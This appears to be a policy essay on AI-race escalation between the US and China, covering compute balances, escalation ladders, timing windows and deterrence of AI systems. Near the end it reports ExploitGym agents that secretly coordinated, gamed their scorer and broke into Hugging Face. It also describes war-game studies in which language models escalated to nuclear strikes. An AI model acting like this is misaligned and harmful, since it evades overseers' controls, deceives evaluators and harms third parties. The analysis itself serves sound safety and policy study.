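China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint is now its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Between 2026 and 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times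 its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

American dominance in chips depends on Washington continuing to withhold them from China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calls undeniable, has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

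China also has advantages on this part of the ladder. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and withholding them works much faster than withholding chips. In May 2025 Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week because it couldn't get enough rare-earth magnets.

China also has plenty of electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes as a way for it to narrow the AI gap. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power, whereas a data centre of actual H100s uses about 1.3. A country with spare power stations can tolerate that inefficiency, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

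It is much harder to tell who is ahead in cyber operations. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, put the United States alone in its top tier of cyber powers and China in the second, but that ranking is now old. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. Parrack, citing a RAND study, says that American AI labs are not on course to be able to keep out a hostile state.

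Parrack also argues that nine times the computing power would let the United States run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. That would help, but the attacker chooses where to strike and may need to find only one weakness. The United States also has far more to guard.

Cyber superiority would be a poor deterrent in any case, because it is hard to prove. As Booth and Reddie noted, a state that demonstrates a cyberattack lets its rival repair the weakness. Both sides could therefore believe that they were ahead.

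The United States is better placed than China to strike its rival's homeland with conventional weapons. It has stealth bombers, missile submarines and bases in Japan. China has few conventional weapons that could reach Tennessee. The Pentagon has reported that China may be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, but American officers watching a launch could not know whether the warheads were nuclear.

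American planners would face serious problems too. Horinger is several hundred kilometres inland, behind Chinese air defences, and Michael Mazarr's estimate that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets applies to attacks on either country. If China couldn't retaliate in kind, it would also have strong reasons to retaliate in some other way, perhaps against American bases in Japan or Guam.

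Neither side dominates at the nuclear level. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile. The American arsenal is about six times as large, but the danger to American cities depends on how many Chinese warheads would get through. A defence that stopped 90% of an attack by 20 warheads would let two through. To let only two of 600 through, it would have to stop more than 99%. Miles adds that a warhead costs much less than the interceptor needed to stop it, so China could afford to add warheads faster than the United States could add defences.

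### Is more infrastructure strength or exposure?

A state with more data centres has more computing power to use against its rival, but also more to lose. Parrack sees America's data centres mainly as a strength. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast.

That is close to what we would expect if research speed rose with the square root of computing power. The same rule suggests that a lab's research would slow by only about 30% if it lost half its chips.

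If each country destroyed one of the other's large sites, the exchange would still favour China, because the United States would lose more computing power both in absolute terms and as a share of its total. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, while the United States has seven to nine times the capacity of China. Colossus 2's share of American computing power is therefore 1.6 to 2 times Horinger's share of Chinese computing power.

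But the United States could rebuild more easily, because it can buy the best chips and China mostly can't. If both countries lost half their computing power, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the United States would probably recover first. The more important American strength is therefore access to new chips.

Large data centres do nothing to prevent model theft, and a bigger lead makes theft more worthwhile. Parrack says the American lead in models is illusory if China can copy them overnight.

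A large AI industry's exposure also depends on how well it can withstand an attack. Frelinger and Mueller would spend money on that resilience whether or not the United States wins the race. Their argument is more convincing for the leader, which has the most to protect, than for a rival with little hope of catching up by other means.

### Taiwan as another theatre

Most of the new chips the United States relies on come from Taiwan, so China could respond to pressure on its AI projects by blockading the island, an example of what Kahn called compounding. The Soviet Union could have withstood the loss of Cuba in the 1980s more easily than the United States could withstand the loss of Taiwan's factories.

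American export controls have reduced what China would lose by blockading Taiwan, because China can no longer legally buy most of the best Taiwanese chips. A blockade would still hurt China, since its industry uses many other Taiwanese chips and the blockade would disrupt its own trade.

A blockade would take years to change the balance in AI. Even if it stopped all growth in American computing power while China's kept doubling every year, China would need about three years to close a gap of seven or nine to one. In practice it would take longer, because the Taiwanese company TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona and many of the chips in Chinese data centres come from Taiwan.

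Fitzsimmons uses Taiwan to show why superior forces may not decide a crisis. Chinese leaders might believe that their regime would not survive a defeat there, whereas in 2017, when he wrote, the American interest lay in abstract goals such as order and credibility. That interest is now less abstract, which could make Washington's threats to defend the island more believable but would also make both governments more reluctant to back down.

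### When climbing looks worthwhile

A rough rule brings capabilities and resolve together, and extends the earlier calculation about strikes to any rung. Let d be the amount by which an action cuts the rival's chance of success, and L the loss the state expects if the rival succeeds. Let r be the chance of retaliation, K the harm that retaliation would do, and c the cost of carrying out the action. The state climbs if

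d × L > r × K + c

Military superiority raises d or lowers the terms on the right. L determines how much risk the state will accept, so it is a large part of what Schelling meant by resolve.

With invented values of L = 100, r = 0.3, K = 40 and c = 2, the expected cost of acting is 14. The state climbs if the action cuts the rival's chance of success by 0.2, which is worth 20, but holds back if the cut is only 0.1, which is worth 10.

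A weaker state might face twice the chance of retaliation and 50% more harm from it, which would raise its expected harm to 38. It could still escalate if it were fearful enough. With d at 0.2, L would have to be more than 190.

A firebreak works by raising r and K for any state that crosses it. Crossing then looks worthwhile only at a higher value of L, but some value is always high enough if the action has any chance of working. The next table compares three actions, again with invented numbers.

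| Action | d | r | K | c | Expected cost | Net gain if L = 100 | Net gain if L = 1,000 | Net gain if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 98 | 998 |
| Conventional strike | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 186 | 1,986 |
| Nuclear strike | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | −900 | −450 | 4,050 |

The state does best by staying with sabotage when L is 100, bombing when L is 1,000, and using nuclear weapons when L is 10,000. The firebreaks are the same in all three columns, but a very large L outweighs them all.

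The last column, however, requires the strange belief that the rival's success would be ten times as bad as nuclear retaliation. If a leader thinks the two are equally bad, K rises along with L, and the rule becomes roughly that d must exceed r. A nuclear strike with a 90% chance of retaliation then never makes sense, because it cannot cut the rival's chance of success by that much in this example.

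Many leaders would probably prefer being dominated to nuclear war, since a dominated country still exists, but they might risk nuclear war to prevent human extinction. If leaders sincerely fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and cause extinction, that fear is therefore more likely to make them cross firebreaks than the fear of domination.

L currently seems fairly low in Beijing. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority there but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, with no moment of strategic defeat approaching. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM because their threats become more believable as officials come to fear superintelligence, but the same fear weakens the firebreaks that would keep a conflict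 limited.

### What the race models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by game theorists at RAND, examines why the two countries might race. Its model has two identical countries, exactly one of which will build AGI first. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk.

The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost on both, for instance from misuse or loss of control, which can be written as S. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

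(0.5 − x)(A − B) > S

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, which makes this gain 12. If S is 5, a country that accelerates alone expects 77, compared with 70 if both stay at the baseline. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 65 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

If S is 20, accelerating alone brings only 62, so neither country wants to be the first to leave the baseline. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it would get 50 instead of 38. The game now has two stable outcomes, and to reach the better one, each country has to convince the other that it will hold back. Reliable monitoring would help.

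In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI probably won't arrive soon, because the ordinary returns from safer AI development count for more and a country that cheats has longer to suffer the consequences. As AGI seems more likely to arrive in the next round, the threat of later punishment becomes less effective at deterring cheating.

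The condition resembles the rule for climbing because in both, a large enough prize outweighs a fixed shared risk. But the model leaves out sabotage and attack, and assumes that the two countries have the same chances and see the same dangers. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal payoffs or different perceptions could change the result. The gap in chips suggests that the real countries are far from identical.

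Philip Root's 2026 paper for RAND, which found mutual sabotage to be the stable outcome, also considers "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Root finds that both these weapons and repeated play make the rivalry more unstable. Repetition can support cooperation in the earlier model, but given Root's result, it isn't a reliable remedy on its own. In both papers, shared risks could make cooperation worthwhile. For Root, these include misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to others.

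*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, distinguishes between building nuclear weapons and using them. If both sides can retaliate after an attack, the decision whether to use them is a "stag hunt", a game in which restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other to show it. Attacks on data centres might fit this description if both countries could always retaliate, but would fit it much less well if the winner of the race could take away the loser's ability to do so.

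### Could AI create dominance at the top?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the most important issue in the AGI race is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. If deterrence held, the winner of the race would not rule the world. But a state that could disable every rival's nuclear weapons would have escalation dominance at the top of the ladder, and could threaten the others without fear of nuclear retaliation.

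The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to a network that an attacker could hack. Submarines hide in huge oceans, where the physics of sound in moving water limits what even an excellent sensor can detect. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable.

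They discuss mainly the American arsenal. China's is easier to attack because it is smaller and has fewer, noisier submarines. An American AI breakthrough might therefore threaten China's ability to retaliate long before a Chinese breakthrough threatened America's.

Mazarr doubts that AI will produce a weapon that disarms a rival. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and over many steps, and he thinks many discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier objected to MAIM on the grounds that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block its rival's attack. That objection is hard to reconcile with his current view, because it depends on the kind of sudden superiority he now considers unlikely. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the possibility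 that AGI might mainly put destructive weapons within reach of many more people, without giving any state dominance.

The belief that one side will soon dominate could be dangerous even if it is false. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to protect their arsenals by giving more people the authority to launch, or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A weak state might threaten to ruin the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defences could not prevent. Each measure would make it harder for a rival to win at the top of the ladder, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

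Even if nuclear deterrence survives, AGI could give its owner dominance on the lower rungs of the ladder. Nuclear weapons did not let the United States stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win conventional wars of that kind much more often, and perhaps to start more of them. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still protect its own territory, but it probably couldn't stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. By Miles's reasoning, the side that kept losing such wars would be tempted to move the fighting to a level where AI helped its opponent less.

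## Whether the speed of AI collapses the rungs

Choosing between levels of force takes time. A coercing state has to act, find out what the action did and wait for the target's response before it can sensibly decide whether to escalate. AI could shorten this process in three ways.

| What gets faster | What step-by-step escalation loses |
|---|---|
| The rival's project (project speed) | Time to try several rungs before the intervention window closes |
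| The attacks (attack speed) | Pauses in which the target can notice, respond or give way |
| Choices on either side, when AI advises leaders or acts for them (decision speed) | Time to reconsider whether to climb at all |

The speed of AI development and the speed of attacks and decisions are separate problems. A project could advance quickly while attacks and decisions stayed as slow as they were in 1965. Two governments could also unintentionally start a rapid exchange of cyberattacks over a project that was years from finishing.

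### Five rungs in eighteen months

The intervention window is the time between detecting a dangerous project and the point after which stopping it no longer helps. Suppose, for illustration, that this window is 18 months (about 548 days) and that each rung takes 45 days: 10 to act, 20 to observe the effect and 15 to hear the target's reply. The five rungs of the MAIM ladder would then take 225 days, so the coercing state could climb the whole ladder and still have more than ten months left.

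An intelligence recursion would change this. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The same speed-up would cut the window in the example to about 55 days, which leaves time for one rung.

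| Speed-up of the project | Window | Complete rungs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 548 days | All five, with 323 days to spare |
| 2 times | 274 days | All five, with 49 days to spare |
| 2.9 times | 189 days | Four |
| 5 times | 110 days | Two |
| 10 times | 55 days | One |

The whole ladder fits as long as the speed-up stays below about 2.4.

The table assumes a constant pace, but a recursion would probably accelerate. If the project started at its old pace and then doubled that pace every six months, it would finish 18 months' worth of work in just under ten months. All five rungs would still fit, but with 71 days to spare instead of 323. A government that planned on the first day would discover the smaller margin only after it had started escalating.

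The coercing state can't solve the problem just by acting faster, because most of the time on each rung is spent seeing what happened and hearing from the target. Even if acting took no time, each rung would still take 35 days, and only one would fit into 55 days. The state could save time by not waiting for replies, but then the target would lose the chance to back down.

### Starting early or starting high

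A government that expects to have time for only one rung may decide to start escalating before the recursion begins. That preserves the milder options, but there is less evidence to act on at that stage. Under the invented false-alarm figures used earlier, a single alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. If a second alarm took two months to arrive, waiting for it would use up all 55 days.

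A state without time to try milder measures first can wait for good evidence and then begin with whatever is most likely to work. Suppose covert sabotage has a 20% chance of stopping the project, an overt cyberattack 40% and a missile strike 70%, and that these chances are independent. A state with time to try all three in order stops the project 86% of the time and has to use missiles only 48% of the time. A state with time for only one attempt has the best chance of stopping the project if it fires missiles immediately, but it then uses missiles every time and succeeds only 70% of the time.

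A target that understands this will expect the first attack to be severe, and may prepare to fight instead of negotiating. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the temptation to act "before their window closes" and cites Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But it also relies on both sides understanding the escalation ladder and being able to follow it, which would be hardest when time is running out.

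### How much faster are AI projects getting?

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, explains that "led" means people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at once. None of the research work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so this was not yet recursive self-improvement.

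Giving AI a higher share of the work may not speed a company up much if its staff then spend their days checking the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed itself by studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

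The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. AI is also easiest to improve on well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

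If the true figure is about two, the rungs have not collapsed. All five still fit in the timing example, though with little margin for carelessness. At 2.9, the top of METR's range, only four fit.

The trend is more worrying than the current level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research as a whole by the middle of 2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The extrapolation relies on a few months of one company's ratings of itself, which is a weak basis for a date. But informed people have recently underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

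Progress can also accelerate without automating research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also putting more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. A coercing state that watched only for automated researchers could miss such an acceleration.

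### Knowing when the window opened

Counting the days in a window helps only if someone knows when it started. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

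METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. Its staff had extensive private data and the company's cooperation, and they still could not be certain. A foreign intelligence agency would have neither. If the window were 55 days long, it would close before an assessment like this one appeared, because this one took more than twice that long.

AI companies could lengthen the window by slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss figures, but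 points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much better at AI research. Both companies are also American, so a promise between them might not reassure the Chinese government.

### Faster attacks

AI could also make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI programs could search continuously for weaknesses and adapt to defences, which would let even novices attempt attacks that now require experts. Attackers might run these programs on cheap open models, so attacks could become more numerous as well as faster.

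Cheap, persistent attacks would make actions on the lower rungs harder to interpret. Suppose a government disrupts one of a rival's data centres for a day as a warning. If criminals are attacking the company that runs it hundreds of times a week, its engineers may not distinguish the government's attack from the rest. They could also mistake an ambitious criminal attack for the work of a hostile state.

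Automation also makes it easier to attack many sites at once. A human team attacking ten data centres one after another gives the target time to respond after the first. A fleet of AI agents could attack all ten in an afternoon. The attacker would then go from a limited disruption to a national one without stopping in between, leaving the target no time to prevent it by making a concession.

This reasoning applies best to attacks that are easy to carry out. A frontier AI developer should be harder to break into than an ordinary company. Stuxnet took years to prepare, though it needed only moments to damage a centrifuge. AI may shorten that preparation too, but a tool that makes common attacks easier won't necessarily make the most difficult ones easier.

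AI does even less to speed up physical force. In June 2025, the United States struck Iran nine days after Israel's first strikes. President Trump spent much of that time deciding whether to attack, while the American bombers needed less than a day to reach Iran.

### Decisions made with AI

Delay of this kind can be valuable. In October 1962, President Kennedy had six days between learning that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade. The extra days moved him to a lower rung than the air strike several of his advisers had initially favoured. He said that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to decide in the first 24 hours.

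AI could give leaders in a similar crisis a plausible analysis and a list of targets within an hour. They wouldn't have to act sooner, but they might if they believed the other side was working equally fast. How much this matters depends partly on what kind of advice AI gives.

An early study suggested that AI might be aggressive when making military and diplomatic decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight imaginary countries that could take actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models they tested escalated to some degree. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the simulated world was simple.

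*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

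The actions came from a 30-step ladder that Payne adapted from Kahn's. Payne gave each step a score but showed the models only the verbal descriptions. Returning to the starting position scored 0, nuclear threats or displays 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Concessions and surrender had negative scores.

Nine games had no explicit deadline and twelve did. The table leaves the games that models played against themselves out of the win counts.

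| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Median peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 in both |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns while losing, and its opponent came to expect more restraint. On turn 19, just before the game would have ended in GPT-5.2's defeat, it launched a large nuclear campaign.

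The models generally climbed through the intermediate steps, but under a deadline both GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes jumped from conventional fighting to strategic nuclear war. A closing window for intervention might produce the same behaviour. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

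Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, and some of the deadline scenarios were about regime survival or fear of a first strike, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to those higher stakes. The number of games is also small, and Claude's typical peak was the same with or without a deadline. Real leaders might act differently from the models because they would have advisers, voters and a personal fear of dying in a nuclear war.

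The deadlines were also set in turns, so they did not give the models less time to think. The study is therefore better evidence of how AI might behave when an opportunity is about to disappear than of how it behaves when it must decide quickly, and the former may matter more to a coercing state. If AI advisers share GPT-5.2's tendency, they could seem moderate through years of routine use and then recommend something drastic when a rival's recursion began. A government would have to test its advisers under deadlines to find out whether they share it.

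Human experts may be more restrained than language models. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security specialists in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The wording of the scenario also strongly influenced the models. An official who described a data centre as an existential threat might therefore get quite different advice from a model than one who described it as a commercial rival.

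### What stays slow

The tenfold speed-up in the timing example may never happen. Research has many stages, and those that don't accelerate soon hold up the rest. Computer scientists express this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if 90% of the work took no time, the other 10% would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the constraint. That constraint could move. The same article reports a test in which Claude's choice of what to do next at difficult points in research matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If AI takes over reviewing and planning as well, the slowest stage might become running experiments, which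 requires chips.

Estimates of how much faster everyone at an AI company would have to work to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times. It reads a model from the AI Futures Project as implying around eight times, and a statement by Anthropic as implying about 40. Nobody knows whether these ratios would hold at higher speeds. If they did, tenfold progress would require people to work roughly 210, 1,000 or more than 200,000 times as fast, respectively. The first might be within reach of a large population of AI researchers, but the last looks hopeless.

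Hardware also limits how fast AI can advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement, but that it could arrive before institutions are prepared. Computing power would then be the only limit on the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Computing power grows slowly by comparison, because an advanced chip factory takes years to build and new power stations can take longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a data centre underground to protect it takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give rivals years to notice it.

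This is a good argument against a recursion that continues indefinitely. It is less useful against one that starts with the chips a developer already has, since better algorithms don't require a new factory. How far a developer could get that way is an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the time needed to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability among the questions researchers have yet to answer, so for now any figure for the length of the window is a guess.

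Coercion might also remain possible after the rival builds superintelligence. The rival would still have to design, test and manufacture new weapons before it could dominate anyone, as Mazarr and CNAS both stress. If that took a further year, the 55 days in the example would become 420, enough for all five rungs. However, some rungs might no longer work, because a superintelligent system would presumably be very good at defending its own computers. The coercing state might be left with only physical attacks. The extra year also would not help a state that fears a loss of control, because for that state the danger begins when the system is finished.

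Finally, 45 days is a peacetime pace. After the American strikes in June 2025, Iran replied the next day and a ceasefire began the day after that. Five rungs fit into 55 days if each takes 11 days, which governments in a crisis can manage if both can see what is happening. Covert sabotage is different because its effect on a training run may take weeks to appear, and the target may never realize that it should reply. The covert rungs at the bottom are therefore likely to disappear first, so a fast climb would consist mostly of open attacks.

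AI could help by speeding up observation. If it cut the time to act and observe from 30 days to five, while the target still took 15 days to reply, two rungs would fit into the 55-day window instead of one. Defenders could use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses before anyone attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its commitments. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system. But in a short window, an inspection that took hours would be much more useful than one that took months to arrange.

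### Wormholes

A crisis can also skip rungs when there is plenty of time. Rebecca Hersman, an American specialist in nuclear policy, described this in a 2020 article, "Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age". She argued that rivals may no longer climb in order from minor provocations to conventional war and then to nuclear threats, and that they can move suddenly from low-level conflict to the strategic level without meaning to.

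Events move quickly once this happens, but she attributes it mainly to how rivals now compete, not to speed. They use disinformation, computer intrusions and deniable forces, which blur the difference between peace and war. They also use new surveillance tools that can reach deep into an opponent's military systems, and the opponent may take this surveillance for preparation to attack. A small act can then threaten something the other side considers vital.

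Sabotage of an AI project could escalate by accident in many ways. Suppose a coercing state secretly disrupts a data centre to delay a training run, unaware that the same building processes data from missile-warning satellites. The target's generals see part of their warning system fail during a period of tension. They may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, which would take the crisis from covert sabotage to the edge of nuclear war in one step. This could happen whether the project was a month or a decade from superintelligence.

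Payne's games contained a simple version of this. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the model affected knew that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Three times a model's move led to all-out nuclear war, but only one of those moves was deliberate. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly or considerably less extreme, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

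The two explanations call for different precautions. Governments need slower AI development or earlier warning if the danger is that projects move too fast. If the danger is wormholes, they need to keep AI training physically separate from military warning and command systems, and to tell each other that they have done so. A pause in AI development would give governments more time to deal with the first problem, but it wouldn't move missile-warning computers out of data centres they share with AI projects.

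## When the rival or the enforcer is itself an AI system

Coercion between states depends on the target government being able to understand a threat and give in to it. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might do neither. Some writers also imagine an AI doing the coercing, stopping dangerous projects on its owner's behalf. Most of this is still theory, but in July 2026 AI agents carried out a large attack that nobody had ordered.

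### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents worked out how to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

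Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task, but they didn't simply hand it in, because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had got the flag improperly. OpenAI had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

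This is some of the best evidence so far on whether AI systems respond to deterrence, and it is discouraging. Fear of detection stopped the agents from cheating in the easiest way, but it didn't make them give up cheating and led them to do something far more serious. These agents were unusual, however, because the model behind most of the activity had been trained to be highly persistent and many of the agents had no honest way to succeed.

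METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not question that model. OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. The account of what the agents did is still fairly reliable because it is based on about 1,300 full records, but it can't show how common such behaviour is.

### What happens to Kahn's assumptions

A ladder like Kahn's assumes that the opponent reads signals roughly as the sender means them, has something to lose, can bargain, and has territory an attacker can find. Each assumption is weaker if the opponent is an AI, and even weaker if the AI has copied its weights to other machines.

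When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one noted that its stolen credential no longer worked. Another guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. A misaligned AI might respond similarly if a government cut off its access as a warning. If there are several copies, the one that receives the warning may be unable to tell the others. Copies do seem to understand each other well, though. METR often saw agents grasp cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models.

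A government can be threatened with the loss of cities, territory or power, but it is less clear what an AI would mind losing. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, write that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. The behavior of the ExploitGym agents gives this some support. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would produce information for the other agents. Some of them thought their own score was already lost, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. But if one copy of an AI will sacrifice itself for the others, a threat to delete one copy is weak. A threat to delete every copy might work if they could all be found.

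Bargaining requires leverage and believable promises. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that humans are most likely to halt an AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. Halting it then hurts both sides, and a credible promise from the AI would avoid that loss. The paper concludes that people should set up any means of making such promises binding while they still have leverage. Copying the AI reduces that leverage, because switching it off in one place no longer stops it. Copying also makes promises less reliable, since a modified copy may not keep the original's promises.

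The effect on targeting is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. It would destroy all of 20 copies only 36% of the time, and all of 100 copies less than 1% of the time. This calculation may overstate the danger, because a frontier model needs many chips to run at full speed, and somebody usually notices when that many chips start doing unexpected work. A copy on a few stolen machines would survive but run slowly.

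| Rung | AI running only on its developer's computers | AI with copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can read its records | Nobody knows how many copies to watch |
| Denial | The developer can cut its power or network access | Limits its growth, if the owners of other computers help |
| Covert sabotage | The developer can alter it without warning | Affects only the copies that someone has found |
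| Open attack | Stops it, but switching it off would be simpler | Destroys some copies and alerts the rest |

OpenAI was dealing with the first column. It had shut down most of the family of internal models by 23 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Every rung of the ladder can still be used in some form to stop an AI, but few can persuade one. This removes much of the reason to start with a mild measure, which might only give the AI time to copy itself. Starting with a severe measure still risks acting on a false alarm.

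### RAND's options of last resort

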